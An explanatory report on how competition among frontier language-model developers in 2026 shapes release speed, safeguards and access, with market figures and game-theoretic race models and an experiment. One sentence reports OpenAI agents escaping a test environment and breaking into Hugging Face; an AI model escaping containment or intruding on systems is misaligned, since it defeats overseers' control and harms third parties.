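# How competition between large language model developers affects release speed, safeguards and public access

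## The developers, what they release and what restrains a release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it first on an enormous amount of writing, and then on examples and ratings that teach it to follow instructions. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the most familiar use, but companies also sell the models as agents, which write software or work through long office tasks with little supervision. Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the highest capability available. They compete hard with one another, and critics, including some of their own chief executives, argue that this competition makes the technology more dangerous than it has to be.

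### Who competes, and for what

At the end of 2026, the main American developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, whose AI division (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) makes the chatbot Grok. Their best-known Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu, also called Z.ai (GLM). MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi also release models.

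Leads in this field are short enough that a few extra months of testing can use one up. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, but the model had slipped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for at least another six months, Fortune (2026) reported. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*.

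The companies compete first for users. OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That is 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a total of about 1.2 billion. Individual users also bring in business beyond their own subscriptions. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing them to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. A developer that keeps a model from the general public therefore gives up some of these later sales as well as subscriptions.

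Developers compete for revenue partly on price. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reported. In one week of October, Chinese models took about 48% of requests on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together took 40.3%. But heavier use doesn't necessarily bring in more revenue. On a similar platform, Vercel, open models processed more than half of all text in August, yet nearly two-thirds of the spending went to Anthropic, TechCentral.ie noted. Customers still pay a high premium for the model they think is best, which gives developers a strong financial incentive to offer it.

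Developers also need scarce computing power and skilled staff, and rivals depend on each other for these resources. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, sales through large technology partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and Anthropic warned investors that these partners could restrict its computing supply or compete with it directly.

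### Why money adds pressure

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic begins trading in the biggest IPO on record*. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock privately, including $10 billion each for Google and Nvidia. Anthropic plans to spend the money on computing, hiring and keeping employees, and general operations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

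Much of that spending is already fixed. According to TechCentral.ie, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and the total nearly doubles when including contracts that are cancellable or still in planning. WPXI gave $900 billion, apparently because it counted more kinds of deal. Anthropic owes the committed money whether or not customers keep buying, and models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in its latest reported quarter. That share overstates the revenue a delay would lose, since many customers presumably move to the newest version and would otherwise have kept paying for the old one. But it does suggest that a developer's revenue is exposed if its newest model is late and a rival's is not.

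OpenAI is under more financial pressure. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. In early December it was still trying to close a funding round already scaled back to $20 billion. OpenAI has cash for now, with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, but it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Its sales also move with its launches. They surged after GPT-6 came out in September and then stalled, largely because of GPT-6.2's lacklustre debut, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Annualized revenue in November was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. The episode suggests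 that releasing models quickly is not enough to increase sales, because GPT-6.2 reached the market but did not impress customers.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how a stock market listing could make a developer less willing to hold a model back. In its scenario, OpenAI releases a stronger chatbot, analysts call Anthropic slow, and investors punish management at the next quarterly results. This is a forecast, and Anthropic's structure gives it some protection. According to its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh shareholders' profit against other interests, including the responsible development of AI. Outside shareholders cannot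 remove management, but they can sell their shares, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise capital and lowers the value of employees' stock.

TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic warned investors its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept no such limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from the filing that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what rivals do, but will take other steps to slow down only if the whole industry does.

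### The launches of September 2026

In September, Amodei called for pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the call. Ten days later, Anthropic released what it described as its most powerful model yet, The Business Times reported.

Chinese and American developers released many models in September, with some launches on 22 September almost simultaneous. Ten leading Chinese companies released 16 models, according to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The big American developers launched or updated "at least 10-12", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？* explained that Nikkei counted only newly developed models, including image and speech generators. The American figure also includes variants and updates of existing models, so the two numbers are not directly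 comparable.

Figures from the ranking site BenchLM, which UDN also gave, allow a better comparison because they cover only language models. American companies released 59 from January to September. Eight Chinese companies released 39, with 2 in the first quarter, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. In the third quarter the Chinese group therefore released nearly seven models a month, about the American average for the nine months. But a count of launches is poor evidence of haste. Several of the Chinese models released in September were small, cheap versions for routine work, and a company that releases one product in four sizes has not necessarily tested any of them less.

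### Forms of release

Releasing a model means making it usable outside the company that built it. Forms of release differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use (not yet a release) | The company's own staff and systems | Change the model or shut it down at will |
| Access for chosen partners | Organisations that the developer has approved | Vet each user, watch what they do, withdraw access |
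| Paid access | Customers of the developer's app, of its programming interface (API) or of a cloud company | Filter and monitor use, close accounts |
| Free public access | Almost anyone | Filter and monitor use, with little knowledge of who the users are |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing, for copies that people already have |

Internal use matters because a model can do harm, or speed up work on its successor, before customers can use it. Anthropic's models already contribute to the company's research.

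In a staged release, the developer gives access to successively larger groups and watches for harm at each step. Not every gradual launch is a staged release in this sense. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that OpenAI began rolling out a new GPT-6 interface on 7 October to paying customers first, with free users to follow. That order may reflect revenue as much as caution.

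According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, open weights became the usual choice in China after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Chinese laboratories hurried to catch up, many of them building at first on Meta's downloadable Llama model. Meta, OpenAI and the French company Mistral have also released open weights. A company that is behind can win users from rivals that charge by giving its model away. This also undercuts the rivals' access limits, because someone turned away by one company can download another's model.

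The phrase "public-domain use" sometimes stands for use by the general public. It has nothing to do with copyright in this context.

### Safeguards

A safeguard is anything that lowers the chance of harm from a model. The main ones are these:

- **Testing before release.** Staff or outside evaluators try to find out what the model can do, for example whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it behaves as its developers intend.
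- **Safety frameworks.** A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It commits the company, at least on paper, before the test results are in.
- **System cards.** A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It prevents no harm by itself, but it lets outsiders judge whether the testing was adequate.
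- **Usage filters.** Automated classifiers read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Monitoring systems look for patterns of abuse across many conversations.
- **Access limits.** The developer restricts a model, or some of its abilities, to users whom it has checked. Anthropic calls its arrangements of this kind trusted access programs.
- **Security.** The company protects the model's parameters from theft.

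Each of these safeguards can make it harder to compete. Testing takes time, filters turn away some legitimate customers, and access limits shrink the market for the product. The safeguards can also fail. *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, NDTV Profit's summary of Anthropic's warnings to investors, says filters and monitoring may be "circumvented, outdated or inadvertently disabled", and checks on customers vary by sales channel. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic also conceded that some abilities may be discovered only after a model is in use, and that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. These warnings show that Anthropic considers the problem real enough to disclose, but they do not show that it has skimped on testing, because companies about to sell shares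 routinely list everything that could go wrong.

### What the claim says

To say that competition drives less-constrained deployment is to make a claim about what would have happened otherwise. With weaker rivalry, the same company, with the same model in hand, would have done at least one of the following:

- released the model later;
- tested it longer or more thoroughly before release;
- restricted its use more, through tighter filters, narrower access or a refusal to publish the weights.

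Competition can affect release speed, safeguards or public access without affecting the other two. A company that has completed all its tests may launch a week earlier because of a rival, which changes only the release date. Another may test for months and then publish its model's weights because a competitor did, which loosens restrictions on access. Evidence that competition affected one of these outcomes therefore does not show that it affected the others.

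A company's hurry to release a model also doesn't prove that competition is the cause. A developer with no rivals but $417 billion of computing to pay for would still want its new model on sale soon. Rivalry may well be why a developer signed such large contracts, but that claim needs its own support. Customers' demand for better tools and a sincere belief that the models do good also encourage faster releases. Amodei's call for pacing and Anthropic's launch ten days later are consistent with competitive pressure, but equally consistent with the company thinking its model was ready.

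Rivalry between companies also differs from rivalry between states. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers under the same government, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba. The United States and China are competing for military and economic power, and NDTV reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown by American developers on the ground that "whoever wins AI, wins". In practice people mix the two. Amodei asked for a slower pace and in the same period described a Chinese lead as a grave risk to national security. A DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing gave a roughly commercial reason: he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. The difference matters most for remedies. An agreement among American companies could ease the pressure they put on each other without reducing the pressure from China.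 Tighter controls on chip exports might slow Chinese developers, but OpenAI would still be trying to catch up with Anthropic.

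## Why a race could make developers less careful

The usual argument that competition makes AI developers less careful is about incentives. It doesn't assume that executives are reckless or that they underestimate the danger. It holds that sensible people in a certain kind of race will take risks that all of them would rather avoid. A race, in this argument, is a contest in which a developer gains by arriving before its rivals and can arrive sooner by taking less care. The argument has five premises:

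1. Arriving first pays.
2. Care costs time.
3. A developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
4. Rivals respond to one another.
5. No one can bind the rest.

### What would make each premise false

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all affiliated with OpenAI, gave several reasons why being first to market might benefit a company. The first company to offer a product can win customers who later find switching inconvenient, and can secure hardware, data and skilled staff before they become scarce. But a follower can build on the leader's research, learn from its experience with customers and wait for clearer regulations. Some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore described their scenario, which assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, as pessimistic.

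Competition to build the best large language model has no obvious end. A developer leads for a few months and then has to defend its lead. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, and they think the argument that a race could make developers less careful still applies if the companies are close together and no leader is entrenched. It would not apply if followers could copy a new model so quickly and cheaply that a few months' lead earned nothing. Customers pay more for the best model, which suggests that this is not yet the case.

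Being careful most clearly slows a company when it has to stop work. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Testing before release also causes delay, unless staff can do it while other work continues. Filters and access limits less clearly slow a developer, since it could be the first to build a model and still restrict who uses it. If customers pay more for a safer product, the extra revenue may make up for some of the delay.

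A disaster would hurt the company that caused it, but much of the damage would fall on other people. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the term "hazard externality" for the danger that a developer's speed creates for others and that the developer doesn't take into account. Askell and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens that might have had faulty brakes. Brake failure would have endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Courts can make a manufacturer pay for such injuries, but they can't collect more than the company and its insurers have. A developer may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

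Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not compete by dropping safety trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. If the law made AI developers do the same, the third premise would be much weaker.

A developer that saves time by cutting its testing pushes its rivals down the ranking, which gives them a reason to cut their own. This would not happen if the leader were too far ahead to catch, or if developers ignored what their rivals did. Developers can see when a rival launches a model but know much less about how long it tested, so they may respond to carelessness they have only imagined.

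Developers might slow down if each could be sure that the others would too. Two chief executives suggested they would favor a joint pause at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. American developers also fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). A law or treaty that covered every serious competitor, with inspectors who could detect cheating, would assure each developer that the others were slowing down too.

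### A model of the race

The best-known formal version of the argument is nearly a decade older than ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
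- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes who wins if µ is 10 but decides the race if µ is close to 0. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. It can also stand for the profit that a company loses by coming second, so e can be high even if companies don't hate each other.

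Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. In this case, all teams face the same choice, and the solution is a safety level s that no team wants to change if all the others choose it too. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

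At such a point each team wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This has two effects on its expected payoff:

- **Gain.** The team's score rises by ε, and its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, while letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.
- **Loss.** The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε × 1/n.

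If the gain is larger than the loss, the team will cut its safety further. If it is smaller, the team will take more care. The equilibrium is therefore where the two are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

This holds when µ is less than en. When µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team risks less by lowering its safety. The gain from lowering safety does not depend on the number of teams, but a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway, so it will seldom suffer the consequences.

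With µ = 1 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 0.50 for two teams and 0.80 for five. Two teams can reach the 0.50 risk step by step. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.50. If one lowers its safety to 0.90, its chance of winning rises to about 0.60 and its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The other team's best reply is about 0.70, the first team then does best at about 0.62, and the replies approach 0.50. Each team then wins half the time again, but the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25.

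The example also shows that a race can be dangerous even when one competitor's carelessness does not harm the other. When e = 1, the losing team gets nothing whether or not the winner's AI works, so it loses nothing more if the winner is careless. The teams still cut their safety in half because each is trying to take the prize from the other. Making developers pay for all the damage they cause would therefore help, but might not remove the pressure to hurry.

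A careless rival can add to that pressure. If a team expects its rival's AI to fail, it has less to gain from letting that rival win, and so more reason to win first. This is true even of a team with no enmity, which would be content for a careful rival to succeed.

### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability but not their rivals', and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

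| Number of teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The largest difference is for two teams with e = 0.5. They are completely safe if they know nothing, but have a 42% risk of disaster if they know each other's capability.

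When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is greater than e.

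With e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.10 means a 90% risk of disaster. When µ = 1 and there are two teams, the leader is ahead by 1/3 on average, which gives a 67% risk. With five teams, the average lead falls to 1/6 and the risk rises to 83%.

A team that doesn't know its position in the race is more careful because it might already be winning, in which case cutting corners would only make its own AI more dangerous. A leader that knows a rival is just behind also knows that it could lose the race by working carefully. Knowing only its own capability can also make a team less careful if it is weak, because it would rarely win with full precautions and so gives up little by dropping them.

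With e = 0.5, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own, because a team with a clear lead can see that it has time to be careful. Adding competitors can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, since the best of five teams is less likely to be a weak one.

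Today's developers are somewhere between these cases. They can follow public rankings of each other's released models, but they know less about the models rivals are still using internally.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replaced this rule with a formula in which a higher score only improves a competitor's chances. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners improves those chances so little that both sides choose complete safety. Making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. In the case they plotted, it becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Their model is about two countries building a military technology,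 but companies' research also involves luck.

The race in the model also became more dangerous without the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If safety depends on both sides, each side benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. This version is closer to the market for language models, where several developers have powerful systems in use at once and any of them could do serious harm.

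In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies were regularly publishing their results and still investing heavily in safety, contrary to the original model's predictions. This is a fair objection to the model's most extreme results, in which close rivals take almost no precautions, but it doesn't show that the companies invested as much in safety as they would have without competitors.

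A more basic problem is that the teams choose their level of safety once, and then the race is over. Real developers release model after model, so they can watch a rival, retaliate if it cuts corners and build a reputation for keeping promises. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation is generally easier when the same parties meet repeatedly, so a one-shot model tends to be too pessimistic. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make a similar criticism in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and at some levels of risk both racing and holding back can be equilibria. But if AI starts to improve so fast that one company can pull decisively ahead, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

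The single prize is also unrealistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell language models at the same time, and a company that falls behind in one quarter may lead in the next. A lower e can partly account for this, since it makes coming second less bad. The cases with e = 1 are extreme because, in them, losing to a rival is no better than causing a disaster. For most companies, a catastrophe would surely be much worse than a fall in market share.

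Lowering e doesn't remove the danger. Suppose a disaster is ten times as bad for a team as losing the race, so e = 0.1. With µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the teams choose complete safety whether there are two of them or five. But if all capabilities are public, the formulas still give a risk of about 10% with two teams and 22% with five. The teams are safe in most of these races, and nearly all the danger comes from the close ones.

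These numbers are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for the AI industry, and real developers don't know how to guarantee complete safety, however long they wait. In the journal version of the paper, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) made their practical conclusions conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. The model does show that it is logically possible for careful, well-informed teams to end up with a level of risk that none of them wants. Estimating the size of this effect among actual companies requires empirical evidence.

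### When companies could cooperate

Askell and colleagues used a simpler game to work out what might get companies out of this situation. Two companies each decide whether to "cooperate", which means keeping their investment in safety at an acceptable level, or to "defect". Cooperating doesn't mean that they stop competing for customers or in research. The letters show one company's payoffs:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
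|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | a | b |
| **The company defects** | c | d |

Let p be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will cooperate. It should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The two companies have a collective action problem if this condition fails for both of them even though a is greater than d, so that both would be better off if both cooperated. Five things make cooperation more likely:

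- **High trust:** each company thinks that the other will probably cooperate (p is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot if both cooperate (a is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (b is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting a careful rival (c is low).
- **Shared downside:** both do badly if both defect (d is low).

Trust does not help with every set of payoffs. If a = 3, b = 0, c = 4 and d = 1, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 1 + 3p, so defecting is better by 1 whatever p is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a company in it should defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. If fines or angry customers reduce c from 4 to 2, defecting is worth 1 + p, and the company should cooperate if p is more than one half. Talks between companies and inspections of their work can then help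 by giving each company reason to trust the others.

A close race raises c, because saving a little time is more likely to put a company in front. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder. A company that thinks the risks are small sees little wrong with defecting, and its more worried rivals know this, so they expect less cooperation from it.

It is not clear that AI developers have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, although people often describe the race that way. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would gain most by continuing while the others paused, but Hassabis and Amodei said that they would favour a pause if everyone else paused. Their answers better fit payoffs under which each developer would pause if it trusted the others to do the same. But they are weak evidence, because a chief executive risks very little by saying yes to a pause that nobody expects.

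*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that choose between racing and pausing, and allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing to the other side. If leaders think the catastrophe would be bad enough, each country prefers to pause as long as the other does too. If they are less worried and the countries are nearly level, both race. The outcome depends on how dangerous decision-makers believe AI to be, so an alarming accident could move the same companies or countries from racing to preferring a mutual pause.

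Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is too simple. Real companies can choose how much to invest in safety, not just between two options, and they may invest too little without meaning to. An agreement to develop AI responsibly may also be so vague that nobody can tell who has broken it.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

Economists have studied risk-taking in contests for decades, but few experiments have put people in a repeated technology race where moving faster is riskier. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran such an experiment online. They paired volunteers and told each to act for a company in a race for technological supremacy.

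In each round, both players chose between developing their technology in a "Safe" or an "Unsafe" way. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points at once:

| Choices in a round | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Both choose Safe | 1 each |
| One chooses Unsafe, the other Safe | 2.4 for Unsafe, 0.6 for Safe |
| Both choose Unsafe | 2 each |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two players split them if they were level. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no such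 risk. A hundred points were worth £2, and participants received £2 for taking part plus a bonus of up to £5.

The payoffs create a dilemma in two of the three groups. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would finish with 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points each with a maximum risk of 60%, and about 7 with a maximum of 90%. With a maximum of 10%, they could expect about 61 each, slightly more than if both had always chosen Safe.

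Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round onwards both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a person's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

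The rules may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even when the maximum is 90%. A player in either group could therefore get slightly ahead at little risk.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups. This suggests that a large enough change in personal risk does affect behaviour. But the groups also differed in other ways. In the 10% group, 69% of participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

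Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People chose Unsafe more often if their opponent had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For someone who had just played Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high. People also chose Unsafe less often when they were ahead (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds by about a quarter.

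The finding about the opponent's choice is more convincing because it appears in every version of the main regression that tested it. It was weaker in a different type of model that the researchers had preregistered, where the coefficient of 0.282 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The finding about being ahead is fragile. It was not significant when the regression left out each player's first choice, and it reversed among people who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent: the further ahead they were, the more likely they were to play Unsafe again. The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. Theory is also inconclusive, since Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) concluded in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a country that is behind may avoid a risky technology until it catches up, if the two sides are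 only moderately hostile.

All these patterns come from exploratory analysis, so researchers would need to test them again on new participants. The results are also associations, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as the effect of one move on the next, since a player's last move depends on everything that happened earlier in the game.

### What this can show about companies

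The experiment supports the premise that rivals respond to one another. Strangers playing for a few pounds tended to match an opponent's risky choice, and many kept taking risks in groups where both players would have earned more by being careful. Players did not have to be unusually fond of gambling to behave this way. If executives react similarly, one developer's decision to cut its testing could lead others to do the same.

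Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show that competition makes people less careful. That would have required a comparison group that developed the same technology alone, or one with a much smaller prize for finishing first. The experiment also doesn't test whether people take more risks when others bear the harm, because a setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk.

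Players also had much better information than companies do. They saw their opponent's choice after every round, labelled as Safe or Unsafe. Anthropic can see when OpenAI releases a model but not everything that OpenAI left out of its tests, and the two companies may disagree about which tests matter. If developers cannot see one another's shortcuts, they may copy them less, or they may assume that their rivals are taking serious ones.

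Finally, a company's launch, unlike a choice one person makes within two minutes, can be influenced by engineers, lawyers, directors and investors, who all have reputations and careers to protect. Some may slow a hasty executive down, while others may push for an earlier date. The stakes are also billions of dollars instead of a £5 bonus, and it's hard to know whether that makes people more careful or more determined to win. Evidence about companies has to come from their own conduct and records, including how long they tested before and after a rival's launch, what they left out, and what their staff wrote about the reasons at the time.

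## When rival firms race and when they hold back

In the 2013 model, each team makes a single decision, has unlimited resources and cannot react to its rivals. Economists published three models in 2026 that drop some of these simplifications. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn gave firms limited resources in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Gan tried to work out how much of the hurry comes from the prize for finishing first.

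### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI's arrival. The main result is that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

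A small example with invented rules and numbers, much simpler than the published model, shows how this can happen:

- The industry has two units of resources, divided equally among the firms.
- A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed.
- The winner's AGI is safe with a probability equal to the number of units that the winner spent on safety.
- Winning with a safe AGI is worth 100 to a firm, and a rival's safe AGI is worth 0. A disaster costs every firm 100, whoever caused it.

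With two firms, each has one unit to divide between speed and safety, and in equilibrium it puts 0.20 into speed and 0.80 into safety. If one firm moves another 0.01 from safety to speed, its chance of winning rises by about 1.2 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth 80, so the firm gains about 1. But its own AGI also becomes one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which would change the firm's payoff from +100 to −100. This risk matters only if the firm wins, which happens half the time, so the firm also loses about 1 and has no reason to make the change.

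As in the 2013 model, a firm with more rivals has less to lose from its own carelessness. It also has more firms to take the prize from. The equilibrium changes like this:

| Number of firms | Share of resources spent on speed | Chance that the winner's AGI is safe | Average value of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 36% | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −43 |

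Most of the fall in safety in this example comes from smaller budgets. If four firms still spent only 20% of their budgets on speed, each would have a 40% chance of a safe AGI, because each has half as much to spend as it would in an industry of two. The shift towards speed lowers that chance somewhat further.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that firms share a fixed pool of resources. A new competitor takes some chips and researchers that others would have used, but it also brings its own investors' money, and chipmakers can build more factories over several years. Gan assumes the opposite, that each firm keeps its own computing power however many others enter. In that model, extra firms still make the race faster if the danger from the industry as a whole stays the same at a given speed. If every new firm adds a danger of its own, each firm may slow down somewhat as the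 industry grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five firms.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the example, winning has an expected value of zero with three firms and a negative expected value with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this value reaches zero the critical market size. A firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the market is smaller than that. In larger markets, firms still race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

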